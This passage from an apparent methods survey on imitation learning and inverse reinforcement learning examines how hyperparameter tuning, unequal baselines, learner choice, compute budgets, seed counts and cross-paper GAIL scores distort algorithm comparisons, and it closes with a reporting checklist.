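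| Algorithm | Tuned settings | Settings moved by 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Implicit cloning | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| DAgger, which queries the expert | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| GAIL | 0.44 | −1.35 |
| Action-chunking transformer | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Diffusion policy | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Expert | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Drolet and colleagues standardised each set of runs separately, so the two columns are on slightly different scales and each number is best compared with the expert's in the same column. GAIL did a little better than the expert with tuned settings, but after the small changes it was the only algorithm that did far worse.

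The result is a fair warning about GAIL, but a 15% change matters more for some settings than others. It hardly matters for a learning rate, which researchers usually vary by factors of two or more. But lowering GAIL's discount factor $\gamma$ by 15%, from 0.99 to 0.84, makes the agent look ahead about 6 steps instead of 100. This alone could ruin performance on a long insertion task, and cloning has no discount factor. Changing $1-\gamma$ by 15% would be a better test, since it gives discount factors of about 0.989 and 0.992.

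Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, propose a score for whether a hyperparameter needs tuning again on each new task, and apply it to Atari games. They rank the hyperparameter's values on each task. For each value, they divide the difference between its best and worst rank by the largest possible difference, then average the results over all values. If three learning rates rank first, second and third on one task and third, second and first on another, the results are 1, 0 and 1, and the score is 0.67. A score of 0 would mean that the ranking is the same on every task, so a user could keep the published value. An IRL researcher who has already tuned the discriminator's learning rate on several tasks could compute its score without any new runs.

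### Unequal treatment of methods

Researchers have little reason to tune competing methods as carefully as their own. Obando-Ceron and colleagues describe an example from ordinary reinforcement learning. In 2019, a new algorithm called SiMPLe beat the established Rainbow at learning Atari games from 100,000 actions, but Rainbow's settings had come from a benchmark with 500 times as much experience. Other researchers then tuned Rainbow for the shorter benchmark, without changing the algorithm, and Rainbow beat SiMPLe.

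Equal tuning is hard to define because a new method may have more settings than an old one. In one group of experiments, *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) picks the learning rate that suits a competing method and uses it for all methods, including the new one. This puts the new method at a disadvantage, so a win is more convincing. In other experiments, the paper reports the expected score of the best model after trying a fixed number of random settings. Plotting this score against the number of settings tried would show where method X overtakes method Y in the earlier example.

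The reinforcement learner inside the method can matter as much as tuning. Orsini and colleagues found that PPO needed far more experience than SAC and two other off-policy learners, which performed about equally well. The original GAIL used TRPO, which is on-policy like PPO. If a new method uses SAC and its GAIL baseline uses TRPO, much of the new method's lead may come from SAC. A fair comparison uses the same learner in both methods.

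Algorithms are hard to compare on an equal budget because the budget can be counted in demonstrations, practice episodes, computing time or queries to the expert. In the peg task, GAIL needed 128,000 practice episodes and about two days for each policy, while other algorithms gave suitable results within hours. Cloning needed no practice. With a budget of 50 demonstrations, GAIL and the diffusion policy come out about equal. With a budget of one hour of computing, GAIL may not finish, and 128,000 episodes would be infeasible on a real robot. DAgger used no fixed set of demonstrations and instead queried the expert for actions in the states it reached.

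Environment steps used for tuning also count toward the budget. Trying 25 settings of an adversarial method for a million steps each uses 25 million steps, even if the paper reports one million. Measuring state divergence takes further episodes, so a cloned policy tuned on that measure has used the environment and no longer counts as an offline method.

### Too few seeds

Training the same algorithm with the same settings gives a different result for each seed. The table shows made-up normalised returns for two methods with eight seeds each.

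| Method | Returns | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10, 0.85, 0.88, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.94, 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Q | 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.83, 0.85, 0.86, 0.88, 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Here it drops P's failed run and ranks P first, while the ordinary mean ranks Q first.

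They also recommended bootstrap intervals, which show how much a result might change with other seeds. To find the interval for P, a program draws eight returns at random from P's eight, allowing repeats, and takes their mean. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the means forms the interval. The interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.93 for P and from about 0.81 to 0.87 for Q, so the data can't show which method has the higher mean. When there are several tasks, the program resamples the seeds within each task.

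The interquartile mean doesn't remove the uncertainty. Its interval for P still reaches down to about 0.7, because about 7% of the resamples contain P's failed run three or more times, which leaves at least one copy in the middle half.

With fewer seeds, researchers may miss the failure. If one run in eight fails, there is a 51% chance that five seeds will all succeed and a 67% chance that three will. Five seeds are common in this literature, and some of the studies described earlier used three.

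The interquartile mean also excludes the lowest-scoring quarter of runs, so it can hide how often a method fails. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a researcher can see that a run has failed and start another. An IRL user who lacks the true reward may not notice the failure and may deploy the failed run. A method that fails one time in eight could then be worse than a slightly weaker one that never fails. Papers should report the share of failed runs next to the interquartile mean.

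Running more seeds on the same task does not show how a method would perform on other tasks. Kim and colleagues resample tasks as well as seeds, so their intervals account for variation in both. Even with 80 training runs, their interval for the training loss ran from 0.01 to 0.93.

### One baseline in several papers

Many papers use GAIL as a baseline, so its scores show how far results can differ between papers. The table compares its scores in Ho and Ermon's 2016 paper introducing GAIL, the IQ-Learn paper by Garg and colleagues, and the TDIL paper. Percentages are relative to the demonstrator's return in the same paper.

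| Paper | Environment version | Demonstrations | GAIL on Hopper | GAIL on HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Ermon | v1 | 4 | 3,614 (101%) | 4,516 (101%) |
| Garg and colleagues | v2 | 1 | 3,253 (92%) | 3,080 (60%) |
| Chiang and colleagues | v3 | 1 | 3,209 (78%) | 693 (5%) |

The Hopper returns are close together, so the drop from 92% to 78% comes almost entirely from the difference in the demonstrator's return, which was 3,533 in one paper and 4,114 in the other.

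The HalfCheetah results are harder to explain. The demonstrators' returns were 4,463, 5,098 and 15,251, so dividing by them exaggerates the differences. Chiang and colleagues warn that their stronger demonstrations might lead to different results from those in earlier papers. But GAIL's raw return also fell, from 4,516 to 693. Using one demonstration instead of four could account for some of the fall between the first two rows, but not for the fall between the last two, which both used one.

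Training length is another candidate. Ho and Ermon trained for about 25 million steps with an on-policy learner, and Chiang and colleagues for 3 million. Variation between seeds is not a plausible explanation, because the returns in the last row varied by only about 158 across five seeds. Neither is the choice of checkpoint, because picking by true return can only have raised the 693. The other remaining candidates are the stronger demonstrator, who may have been harder to imitate, and differences in tuning and code. The published figures can't separate these effects.

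Ant shows a similar gap. GAIL scored 966 from one demonstration in the TDIL paper, but 5,660 in the study by Pan and colleagues when trained only on an expert's steps. Ant gives a survival bonus of 1 per step for up to 1,000 steps, so 966 is about what a robot would score by standing still.

A new method that beats GAIL by 500 points in one of these papers has therefore shown an advantage only over that paper's version of GAIL. Copying a baseline's score from another paper is worse, because all the differences in the table can then bias the comparison for or against the new method.

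### What shared code and controlled comparisons can fix

Shared implementations remove some of these differences, such as the one found in the DERAIL tests, where three public versions of GAIL differed in whether they prolonged an episode or ended it. The best known shared implementation is the imitation library, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, which includes behavioural cloning, DAgger, GAIL, AIRL and maximum causal entropy IRL. IL-Datasets provides shared demonstrations.

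A comparison can be unfair even when the methods share code. A library's default settings suit the tasks its developers tried, and a researcher can still tune one method and leave another at its defaults. Any mistake in the shared code will carry over to every paper that uses it.

Publishing search ranges lets other researchers repeat the search or see that it left out a value. Hussenot and colleagues list theirs, which for the adversarial method include discriminator learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and discount factors of 0.9, 0.97 and 0.99. However, ranges may have been chosen using the true reward. Orsini and colleagues used true returns both to check that their ranges included the best values and to remove poor options after the first stage. A researcher who reuses these ranges benefits from that work on similar tasks, but the ranges may be wrong for a new task.

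*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, first released in 2021, is a controlled comparison of six algorithms. Arulkumaran and Lillrank rewrote them to use the same off-policy learner, SAC, and gave each the same tuning budget and D4RL demonstrations of the MuJoCo robots. Behavioural cloning was a strong baseline when demonstrations were plentiful, and GAIL with its later improvements performed consistently well across different numbers of demonstrations. GAIL's performance here is very different from the 5% in the table, which suggests that many papers compare their methods with a weak version of GAIL.

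The benchmark still limits the comparison because its demonstrators were trained agents and its scores measure policies rather than recovered rewards. Giving every method the same learner can also disadvantage a method designed for a different learner, as the logit shift shows. Reporting results for both on-policy and off-policy versions of AIRL would be fairer.

### What a comparison should report

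A reader can judge a ranking only if the paper gives enough detail to rule out the other explanations. For every method, including the baselines, it should report:

- how the researchers chose the settings and the checkpoint, and the result under a choice that didn't use the true reward
- the search range and the number of settings they tried
- the reinforcement learner, the observation normalisation and any part of the published algorithm that they changed or removed
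- the number of demonstrations, environment steps and expert queries, and the computing time, with the tuning runs included
- the return for every seed, an interval for the average and the number of failed runs
- the effect of small changes to the chosen settings
- the return of the same learner trained on the true reward
- the return of behavioural cloning, tuned with equal effort on the full demonstrations

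If computing time is limited, it is better to compare fewer methods than to run fewer seeds or tune the baselines less. A careful comparison with behavioral cloning and one well-tuned version of GAIL is more informative about a new method than a table of ten baselines at their default settings.
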